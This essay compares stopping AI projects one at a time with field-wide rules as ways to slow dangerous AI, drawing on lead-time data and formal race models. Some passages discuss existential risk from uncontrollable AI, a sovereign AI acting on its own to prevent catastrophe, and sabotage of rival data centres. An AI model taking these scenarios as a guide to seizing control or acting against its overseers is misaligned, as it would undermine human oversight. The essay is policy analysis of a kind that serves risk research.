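# Stopping AI projects one by one or restraining the whole field: which slows dangerous AI development?

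## What are the two approaches, and what counts as slowing AI?

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, have proposed many ways to slow its development, which follow two broad approaches. Attrition tries to slow a field by stopping its projects one at a time, while the others remain free to continue. A policy lever, such as a law, a treaty, a supply control or a professional norm, changes what many projects do at once. A common rule is a limit, set by a lever, that binds every project in a country, an industry or the world.

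Fears about AI are mostly about systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set a higher bar for AGI, requiring it to match the most competent humans. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it already exists. Once AI can do AI research, each generation of systems could help build the next, so superintelligence might follow soon after AGI.

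Every plan to slow the field also refers to the frontier and to compute. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers who build them. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, often counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For at least a decade, developers have steadily improved AI performance by using more data and compute, which is why so many proposals concern chips.

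### From one target to the whole field

The main measures lie on a scale that runs from a single target to every project in the world.

| Measure | What it acts on | Who remains free to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring staff away | The researchers of one project | All rivals, and the project itself once it has recruited again |
| A lawsuit | One company | All rivals, unless the ruling sets a precedent |
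| A strike on a data centre | One site | All rivals, and the owner's other sites |
| A chip control | Buyers of certain chips | Projects that own enough chips or can get them elsewhere |
| A national law | Projects in one country | Projects abroad |
| A professional moratorium | Researchers who accept the norm | Anyone who rejects it |
| A treaty | Projects in the member states | Projects in other states, and secret ones |

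The scale measures an action's reach, not its force. Hiring away a rival's best engineers is lawful and mild, but it is still attrition. A treaty is a common rule even if its members enforce it with sanctions or threats of war. People often confuse reach with force, and so assume that stopping a particular project must be violent and that rules must be peaceful.

Some measures also fall between the two approaches. A court ruling against one developer may settle the law for all of them. A chip control against a single rival country leaves every other country's projects alone, and in that respect it resembles attrition between states. Strategists have also proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Each act of sabotage would hit one project, but the standing threat is meant to restrain them all.

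### Three senses of slowing

"Slowing AI" is ambiguous. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, includes three things under the phrase. The first is slower AI progress in general, for example because funding falls. The second is a shift of effort away from work that leads more directly to danger, for instance if concern about very large models moved people and money to other projects. The third is a halt to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. If a kind of system is inherently unsafe, that halt might never end.

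Attrition serves some of these aims better than others. Stopping a project can reduce overall progress, at least until other projects take over its staff, money and customers (a process called replacement). Hiring its researchers into safety work also shifts effort. But stopping projects one at a time cannot halt a category of work, because by definition the remaining projects are free to continue it. Slowing AI in this third sense requires a common rule, or a norm strong enough to work like one.

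It also needs a definition of the category, which is hard to write. In the online debate *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, which predates Grace's essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes said that since nobody knows which line of research will lead to AGI, he did not see how to stop AGI research without also stopping AI research in general. Grace has an answer for the first sense only. Clumsy rules slow broad areas of activity all the time, usually by accident, so a regulator who only wants to slow AI needs little insight into the technology, but one who wants to stop only the dangerous part needs much more.

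Grace's other complaint concerns what people imagine. When they hear "slow down AI", she thinks, they picture industrial sabotage or terrorism, or else an implausible agreement among everyone on Earth, and they drop the subject. Most of the options on her own list are ordinary:

- Decline to advance AI oneself, and persuade researchers, funders and hardware manufacturers to do the same.
- Use negotiation, payment or public criticism on those whom argument does not move.
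- Warn the public, so that concern filters into job choices, company policies and national laws.
- Help researchers who think their own work could be catastrophic to act together.
- Move people and investment from dangerous research to other research.
- Write down precautions in advance for well-defined future situations, and get laboratories to adopt them jointly.
- Reduce the compute available for AI, through regulation, trade policy or the choices of sellers.
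- Publish less of what would help other laboratories, and change scientific publishing so that authors get credit without spreading the details.

Nearly all of these methods are policy measures or steps towards them. The closest to attrition is paying or shaming particular people into stopping, which involves no crime.

Grace makes a similar point about world government. Large populations often behave alike without a central agreement, because each person sees the same reason to avoid something or because others would punish or shun anyone who did it. People tend to think of coordination only as a central agreement that every party has a constant incentive to break. If building a certain system would be bad for whoever built it, good information might achieve much of what a treaty would. But many developers and governments expect to gain from advanced AI, and whether they are right is in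 dispute.

Grace argues that restraint is normal, listing valuable technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also says that countries barely pursue the genetic manipulation of humans, though she knows of no explicit agreement between them. Her list refutes the claim that profitable technologies always get built at full speed. It is weaker evidence about AI, because she offers it partly as guesswork and few of the technologies promised a military advantage to whoever built them first. One participant in the earlier online debate thought that biological weapons had never been crucial to any nation's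 arsenal, whereas armed forces see AI as key to their military advantage.

### How the debate developed

The idea of slowing AI through its hardware is older than the current boom. In a 2012 essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that global regulation of chip factories could delay the software emulation of human brains, and perhaps other AI, because few firms make advanced chips.

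Most of the early literature treated restraint as one option among many. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, divided the field's proposals into action by society, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AGI safe from within. The societal options were to do nothing, integrate AGIs into law and the economy, regulate research, merge people with machines, or give up AGI research altogether. Yampolskiy had proposed boards to review AGI research as universities review medical studies, and the jurist Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk. Wilson had drafted a treaty that would require states to regulate or temporarily suspend dangerous research once an expert body found a "reasonable level of concern". McGinnis argued instead that governments should leave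 AGI development unregulated and fund safe designs.

Sotala and Yampolskiy counted regulation among the more promising medium-term ideas but thought it unlikely to come soon, because mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat. They also argued that making some AGIs safe is not enough, a point that bears on attrition and that they called frequently forgotten. A proposal, they said, needs some mechanism that makes nearly all AGIs safe or prevents the unsafe ones from doing considerable harm.

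In 2022 Grace described active slowing as close to a taboo among people worried about AI. They had spent well over a decade on the technical problem of making AI safe, but dismissed the political problem as hopeless without giving it similar effort. Two years later slowing had become a standard option to compare with others. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares a global moratorium with cooperative development and a bid by one side for strategic advantage, under different assumptions about how hard it is to align AI with human intentions and how soon transformative AI arrives. Cooperative development does best when alignment is fairly easy and timelines are long. A bid for advantage becomes more viable on short timelines, particularly if international cooperation looks unlikely. These rankings depend heavily on how one treats uncertainty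 about alignment. Someone who sees even a modest chance that alignment is very hard may prefer the moratorium, because a catastrophe would be much worse than a delay.

### Why danger persists while new projects can start

In slides from May 2014, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, the philosopher Daniel Dewey noted that an accident that is unlikely in any one use of a powerful system becomes likely over many uses. Dewey (2015) developed this argument in a book chapter, *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*. He concluded that if each AI project carries some existential risk from fast takeoff (a very rapid rise from modest to overwhelming capability), humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially until something ends the period of risk.

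Let p be the chance that any one project ends in catastrophe, and let n be the number of projects that have run. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5 per cent. The chance of survival is then about 60 per cent after ten projects and about 36 per cent after twenty. Stopping one of the first ten raises the chance from 60 to 63 per cent, but it drops back once a new project replaces the one that was stopped.

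Attrition therefore slows the growth of n, and better safety work lowers p. Both slow the decline in the chance of survival, but the decline continues as long as new projects keep starting and the risk from each stays above some fixed level greater than zero. The chance of survival levels off only if risky projects stop, or if the risk per project falls towards zero fast enough that the sum of the risks stays bounded.

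The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the projects' risks are independent. If the danger instead depended on one unknown fact about how AI systems work, the same for every project, the first few powerful systems would largely show whether such systems are dangerous, and a twentieth would add little risk. The truth may lie in between. Projects share methods, and so share some dangers, but they differ in care and in their owners' goals, and Dewey expects many of them to be unable or unwilling to pay for robust safety.

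Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk. They are international coordination; a sovereign AI, which would itself act to prevent catastrophe; a project that uses powerful AI under its own control to prevent catastrophe; and some other decisive technological advantage. Each would put someone or something in a position to govern every project at once, and three of the four involve a concentration of power that many people would find alarming. On this argument, attrition, or stopping projects one by one, has a supporting role. It might hold down the number of projects while somebody puts a lasting arrangement in place.

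### Why many people reject the aim

Many people do not want to slow AI at all, for different reasons. Some see no danger that would justify it. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey includes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who regarded worry about AGI as a distraction from more immediate threats, and the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that superintelligent AGI will never exist because human minds are already universal reasoners. Sceptics today more often question the pace of change. Rendall and colleagues cite the argument that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change an economy.

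Others accept some risk and weigh it against the harm delay would do. AI might speed up medicine, and cures that arrive a generation later would be too late for people who are ill now. Slower economic growth also causes deaths, as Branwen conceded in his essay on chips. Advanced AI might also reduce other threats to humanity, in which case a delay would leave people exposed to them for longer.

In Washington, the most common objection to restraining AI is competition with China. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in 2025 that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes this passage to dispute it. President Trump holds that whoever wins AI wins outright. Advocates of restraint reply that winning may be worthless if the winner cannot control the AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*,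 Roussel and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the expected harm from losing control exceeds the benefit of supremacy, though they concede that competition still dominates.

A last group shares the fear but expects slowing to backfire. In the online debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a campaign for postponement would alienate AI researchers from the people working on safety, and that useful regulation would be very hard to pass. He also warned of an overhang, in which hardware keeps improving while AGI research is stopped, so that whoever resumes the work can advance much faster and probably more dangerously. Other participants feared that rules would delay only the most careful developers, or that enforcement would require intrusive global policing that might fail anyway. The original poster replied that a treaty binding all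 likely developers would avoid delaying only the careful ones, but admitted that the overhang needed more thought.

### Four yardsticks

These objections suggest that a comparison of attrition and policy levers has to measure how long each delays a dangerous capability, meaning the time between the date it would have arrived otherwise and the date it arrives. Nobody can observe the first date, so every estimate rests on a model or a historical parallel. Even a short delay may be worth having. Grace points out that one extra year provides eight billion more person-years, of which only a small fraction has to go into useful work, and that politics and public opinion can shift a great deal in that time.

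The share of projects a rule reaches also matters, but a simple count can mislead because one frontier developer may matter more than fifty small firms that are years behind. Grace criticises treating a rule as worthless if it misses anyone, and she is right when the goal is to buy time. Dewey's argument is stricter about ending the danger, because even one risky project outside the rule prolongs the period of risk.

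Durability is the part of a delay that remains after the measure ends. Suppose a government forbids large training runs for two years while chipmakers keep improving their chips. If developers then use the better chips to make up eighteen months of the lost time, the lasting delay is six months. The delay from attrition shrinks in a similar way when other projects replace the one that closed, sometimes within weeks.

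Side effects are everything else a measure changes, such as postponed medical benefits, research that moves into secrecy and, if the measure is violent, the people it injures or kills. They can outweigh the delay. For example, if a measure slows the developers who spend most on safety but not the careless ones, AGI may arrive later and still be more dangerous.

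## How much delay does stopping one project bring?

If the most capable AI developer vanished tomorrow and nothing else changed, the second-best developer would become the most advanced. The delay would equal the vanished developer's lead, which is the time the second-best developer needs to reach the leader's current level.

Let t₁ be the date on which the fastest project would reach some dangerous capability, t₂ the date for the second-fastest, and so on. If no project is stopped, the capability arrives at t₁. Stopping the fastest project delays it until t₂, a delay of t₂ − t₁, and stopping the fastest k projects delays it by tₖ₊₁ − t₁. Stopping any other project while the fastest continues causes no delay. Nobody knows for certain which project is fastest, so a campaign might stop the wrong one. If it has an even chance of picking the right one, the expected delay is half of t₂ − t₁.

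### Counting the projects

The first survey of active AGI projects, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), listed 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 across 37 countries. The field grew by less than those totals suggest, because the second survey included many projects that the first had missed. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat 72 as a lower bound, since they relied on openly published information.

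Only projects near the frontier count when calculating the lead, and there are far fewer of those. The research group Epoch AI ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one figure. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. When the index began, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete.

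By 1 September 2026, Epoch AI had scored models released that year by 13 developers, seven of them American, five Chinese and one French. Eight developers scored within ten points of the best, five of them American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) and three Chinese (Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

### How long leads last

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the top position changed hands 17 times. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

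Those figures describe models, and a developer often beats its own record. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 times that the record passed from one laboratory to another. The relevant measure for attrition is how long a different developer took to match each record, which can be worked out from Epoch's scores and release dates. OpenAI and Google set seven records between August 2025 and April 2026, and the median time for a rival to match them was about 14 weeks. OpenAI matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro after three weeks. A rival took 18 weeks to match GPT-5.2 Pro, although Anthropic came within a tenth of a point after eight.

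Leads are longer between groups of developers. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. So if every closed developer vanished, the frontier would fall back by only about four months, to models that any newcomer could build on. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Export controls on chips may explain part of that gap. By simple arithmetic, stopping every American developer but no Chinese one would delay the frontier by about seven months.

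### What stopping the leaders would gain

In September 2026 the top two models on the index stood at 167 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) and 165. The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, losing the leader would have delayed the field by about seven weeks. A given gap in capability represents more time when the field moves more slowly. Before April 2024 the frontier rose by about eight points a year, and the same gap would have meant a delay of 13 weeks.

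The third and fourth developers, Moonshot and Google DeepMind, had scored 157.3 and 157.1 at the start of that month. Losing the top two developers would therefore have set the frontier back almost ten points, or about eight months. Losing Moonshot as well would have added only a few days, because Google DeepMind was just behind it.

But these gaps change quickly. The next table uses the scores from 1 September, just before GPT-6 Astra came out, when Anthropic led with 162.5. It assumes a pace of 15 points a year and no response from anyone else.

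| Developers stopped | Best one remaining | Its score | Gap to Anthropic's score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| The above and OpenAI | Moonshot | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 months |
| The above and Moonshot | Google DeepMind | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4 months |
| The above and Google DeepMind | Alibaba | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 months |
| The above and Alibaba | xAI | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5 months |
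| The above and xAI | DeepSeek | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 months |
| The above and DeepSeek | Meta | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 months |
| The above and Meta | Z.ai | 152.0 | 10.5 | 8 months |

Stopping all eight leading developers, in two rival countries, brings about eight months of delay, an average of one month each. Stopping the second developer adds the most, about three and a half months, because the other six are close together and well behind the top two. Stopping five of those six adds less than two months in total.

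If a campaign took months to stop the leading project, another project might also have taken the lead by then. Anthropic led on 1 September, and OpenAI overtook it within days. The frontier has since risen again, to 174 according to Globaia. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page.

### Replacement shortens the delay

The remaining developers would probably speed up, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. When an AI company closes, its researchers look for work, and its rivals are the obvious employers. Its customers will buy the service from someone else. Investors who would have funded it can fund rivals instead, and other developers can rent the computing power it used. How much rivals can absorb depends on what stopped the project. A bankruptcy frees both staff and chips, whereas the destruction of a data centre frees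 the staff but not the chips.

A small change of pace can outweigh the whole lead. Suppose the dangerous capability lies D points above the leader's present level, the follower is g points behind, and the frontier rises at r points a year. Without interference the leader arrives after D/r years. If someone stops the leader and the follower then moves at a new pace r′, the follower arrives after (D + g)/r′ years. The delay is the difference:

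(D + g)/r′ − D/r

If the pace stays the same, the delay simplifies to g/r, which is seven weeks in the worked example. The table below starts from that example's two-point gap and pace of 15 points a year, then varies the follower's pace by amounts invented for illustration.

| Follower's pace after the stop | Capability one year away | Capability three years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 14 weeks' delay | 25 weeks' delay |
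| Unchanged | 7 weeks' delay | 7 weeks' delay |
| 5% faster | 4 weeks' delay | Arrives 1 week early |
| 10% faster | 2 weeks' delay | Arrives 8 weeks early |

The delay disappears if the follower's pace rises by the fraction g/D, which is 13% when the capability is a year away and about 4% when it is three years away. The further off the dangerous capability is, the less the delay depends on the lead and the more it depends on how the remaining developers respond.

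The larger figures may overstate how much rivals would gain, because the freed staff and money would spread over several of them, and extra researchers usually add less than their share once a team is large. Stopping the leader would bring the danger forward only if the follower became faster than the leader would have been. Nobody has removed a frontier developer and measured the effect on the others, and the pauses of 2026 are only a partial test.

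There is better evidence that a project can catch up once it has money and staff. Meta's best model scored 133 in April 2025, about 12 points behind the frontier. The company reorganised its AI work around a new laboratory, and by August 2026 it had reached 155, seven points behind. Thinking Machines, a start-up, entered Epoch's table in July 2026 with a score of 150, which the frontier had reached only 11 months earlier. If a start-up can come that close, another company can soon take the place of an established one that is shut down.

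### Followers who learn from the leader

Followers would slow down without a leader to the extent that they depend on it, as in the top row of the last table, so it would be the opposite error to assume that they would have made the same progress without it. A leader shows what is possible, which saves others from spending money on methods that fail. Followers can study its products, read what it publishes and hire its former staff. They can also steal from it, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any country's advantage in AI short-lived.

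A short lead is weak evidence that stopping the leader would bring little delay. If two developers are seven weeks apart because they are equally capable, stopping the leader gains seven weeks. But if the second developer keeps up by copying the first, stopping the leader could gain far more.

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. By January 2025, DeepSeek, in China, had one with a higher score on Epoch's index, and Google released its own in the same week. It is hard to tell whether the others copied OpenAI in those four months or whether several laboratories had been working on the same idea independently.

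The answer matters because the method sped up the whole field. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, against six points a year for models without the method. If the method had arrived six months later without OpenAI, the frontier would have been about four points lower, a gap that takes three and a half months to close at the faster pace. But stopping OpenAI would have brought this delay only if it happened before the discovery, because rivals who already knew that the method worked would have kept that knowledge.

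### How well an index measures time

All these estimates rely on a rough conversion of points into weeks. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top model on 1 September, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equivalent to about five months of progress. A model that appears one or two points ahead could therefore easily have no lead. In the worked example, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its own Intelligence Index, so by that measure losing either model would not have set the frontier back.

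Scores also shift when Epoch adds new benchmark results. In one edition of its data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but in the September edition Claude Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7. A planner who wanted to stop the leading project would have chosen a different company depending on the edition.

Developers can also tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, and if so, their true lag is longer than the measured one. The measured lag also excludes unreleased models, and a leader may have much better systems than any it has released.

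Even with perfectly accurate scores, a gap in points would not convert exactly into time. The open-weight gap averages eight points, which would take more than six months to close at 15 points a year, but Epoch measures the lag at four months. One reason is that the frontier rises in jumps. A big release immediately widens the gap in points, but it does not change the date on which the frontier passed the followers' present level. The seven weeks in the worked example therefore represent a delay of somewhere between zero and a few months, before accounting for replacement and learning.

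### When stopping one project could matter

The case for attrition was stronger in 2023. Other developers took about a year to match GPT-4, so stopping OpenAI shortly before that release might have delayed the frontier by most of a year, or longer if its rivals' progress depended partly on learning from the model. Similar conditions could return if one developer's AI began to speed up that developer's research substantially. Its lead might then grow from weeks to many months, because its rivals would lack that AI. Stopping that developer would gain much more time, provided the AI did not leak or get stolen.

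Scarce skills have a similar effect. If only a few dozen people understood how to take the next step, and they had published nothing, rivals could not replace them by spending more. Today the necessary knowledge is already widespread: several companies in two countries can build models that are only months behind the best, and open-weight releases give newcomers a starting point. Stopping the leading project would cause much more delay in a field with three projects years apart than in one with eight projects less than eight months apart.

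The delay also depends on when the project is stopped. Rivals need time to hire its staff and turn its money into better models, so they can replace little of its work if the dangerous capability is only weeks away. Stopping the leading project at that point would delay the capability by nearly the project's full lead over the next developer. But this would require knowing what level of capability is dangerous and which project is about to reach it, and the available measures cannot reliably show which developer is ahead.

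## What do formal models say about fewer teams and common rules?

The estimates of delay so far take each developer's pace as given, or change it by an arbitrary percentage. In practice, developers watch their rivals when choosing how fast to go and how much risk to accept, so removing one rival or binding all of them to a rule changes those choices. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models of this competition. The inputs are mostly guesses, so the models cannot forecast a date or a probability, but they show which assumptions favour fewer projects and which favour common rules.

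### One mistaken project is enough

The arithmetic behind Dewey's argument also applies to decisions. If n projects could each build the same dangerous system, and each independently goes ahead with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table starts from five projects with a 20% chance each.

| Change | Projects left | Chance that each goes ahead | Chance that at least one does |
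|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20% | 67% |
| Close one project | 4 | 20% | 59% |
| Close two | 3 | 20% | 49% |
| Halve every project's chance | 5 | 10% | 41% |
| Close three | 2 | 20% | 36% |

Stopping projects one by one has to eliminate at least three of the five to do better than a rule that halves every project's chance of going ahead. When that chance, p, is small, the probability that at least one of n projects goes ahead is roughly n times p, so halving p does about as much as stopping half of the projects.

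*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) derives the formula from honest mistakes. In its model, several people care only about the common good, and each could take some risky step alone. Each person's estimate of the step's value equals its true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, any one person has a 16% chance of thinking the step beneficial. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, however sensible the average one is. AI developers also expect to profit from going ahead, which presumably makes p higher than honest error alone would.

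Most of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose work only if everyone adopts them. One is for each person to require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In their example, each of four people should wait for an estimate a full standard deviation above zero. Another is a majority vote that everyone obeys. If five projects each have a 20% chance of error, the chance that a majority is wrong is under 6%. When each decides alone, the chance that at least one is wrong is 67%.

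Like Dewey's argument, these figures assume that the projects are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty safety test, they would go ahead or hold back together, and the chance of at least one going ahead would be 20% whether there were five projects or one. Closing four of them or having all five vote would not reduce that chance.

A common rule can also fail for every project at once. Suppose the rule halves p, but a government might repeal it and return p to 20% for every project. The rule still does better than closing one project unless the chance of repeal exceeds 69%, and better than closing two unless it exceeds 30%. False assurance is more dangerous than repeal, because a smaller chance of it makes closing one project the better choice. If regulators might certify a dangerous design that all five projects then build, closing one project is better once the chance of that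 error exceeds 31%.

Attempts at restraint can also suffer from the unilateralist's curse. One group can decide alone to block or attack a project, so the more groups are able to do this, the more likely it is that one will misjudge and do it. A treaty that every party must ratify can instead be blocked by a single refusal. If five states each ratify independently with a probability of 80%, the treaty comes into force only 33% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues argue that national laws do not remove the curse either, because the most optimistic country is the most likely to permit the work. They also concede that deferring to the group might have silenced people such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War.

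### Teams that trade safety for speed

In that formula, closing one project does not make the others any more or less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose its own level of care. Their model has five parts:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
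- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI.
- The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

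Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss, so that se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore

1 − μ/(en)

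as long as μ is below en, and zero otherwise.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weaker teams take more risk. Writing k for en − e + 1, the risk of disaster is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

If every team knows every capability, the best team wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead permits. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The risk is then

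1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e, and 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

The next table applies these formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| Teams | μ = 1, nobody knows | μ = 1, each knows its own | μ = 1, all know all | μ = 4, nobody knows | μ = 4, each knows its own | μ = 4, all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
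| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 20% | 34% | 44% |

When skimping on safety gives a team a large advantage (μ = 1), every additional team raises the risk. Removing one of five teams at random lowers it to 50%, 68% or 61%, depending on what the teams know. Halving the enmity among all five lowers it to 20%, 58% or 45%. In all three cases, halving enmity reduces the risk more than removing two teams does, but not more than removing three. The same was true of halving the probabilities in the simpler model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through trust, shared technology, joint projects and common aims.

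Stopping the leading team can fail to reduce risk in this model. Suppose all capabilities are known and somebody stops the best of five teams. The second-best team now leads, and its care depends on its lead over the third. Because the model spreads capabilities evenly, that lead is on average as large as the stopped team's lead was, so the average risk stays at 67%.

Under some conditions, adding teams does no harm. When nobody knows any capability, the risk is zero for any number of teams up to μ/e, which is eight teams in the μ = 4 columns. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams can even lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8, but ten teams at μ = 4 are far more dangerous than five.

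Developers today resemble the μ = 1 teams more closely if skipping a few weeks of testing can decide who leads, which may be the case given the narrow measured gaps between them. But the model describes one race with one winner. It doesn't include time, so it measures danger but not delay. It also leaves out the possibility that the remaining teams hire the staff of a team that closed.

### From 18 months to 69

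*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both time and danger. It is a November 2026 preprint by a single economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and checked the results. Its numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of real risk.

In the model, three equal developers go through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months, and better models make research faster. Knowledge from safety research accumulates and lowers the danger at every later stage. Going slower gives safety research more time but also prolongs the period with systems that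 are already dangerous.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers ruins them all. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. In the racing scenario, which Gan takes from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, the developers put half their compute into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that three self-interested developers would choose that pace. The 18 months are therefore an input to the model, unlike the 69 months under a common rule, which are a result.

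The result comes from comparing the benefit of one more month's delay with its cost. Let V be the amount by which that month lowers the cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ and e is the usual mathematical constant. A common rule that serves the developers' joint interest accepts the month if V is at least r, their monthly discount rate of 0.25%. A developer that chooses alone accepts it only if

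V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each developer considers only its own share of the hazard but gets the full benefit of finishing early. The other term reflects the business that a slower developer would lose to rivals. With three developers, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under the common rule.

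| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing, with a head start half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

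In this table, closing one of three developers adds almost ten months, nearly as much as the common rule that may add no more than a year. Closing one of five adds nothing, because the remaining four still put all the compute they can into research.

The ten-month delay comes from Gan's main version, which assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many developers it has. When three developers become two, each therefore carries half of the hazard instead of a third, which gives it more reason to be careful. Gan also considers a version in which each developer's hazard stays the same whatever happens to the others. Closing one developer then lowers the hurdle from 8.3% to only 7.5%, compared with 5.0% in the main version. By Gan's formulas, the remaining developers would devote between 25% and 50% of their compute to research, and the closure would delay their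 finish by less than four months.

Both versions assume that nobody takes over the closed developer's chips, money and staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. A closure might therefore help even if rivals absorbed all of the closed developer's resources, because it would work like a merger. But the paper finds that consolidation improves welfare only in some settings. In a field with eight developers close to the frontier, one closure would also leave most of the competition in place.

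In Gan's main version, restraint by one developer helps less than closing that developer would. If one of the three cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula, they finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The risk of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The rivals can still win the prize and bear only part of the hazard, so most of their reasons to hurry remain.

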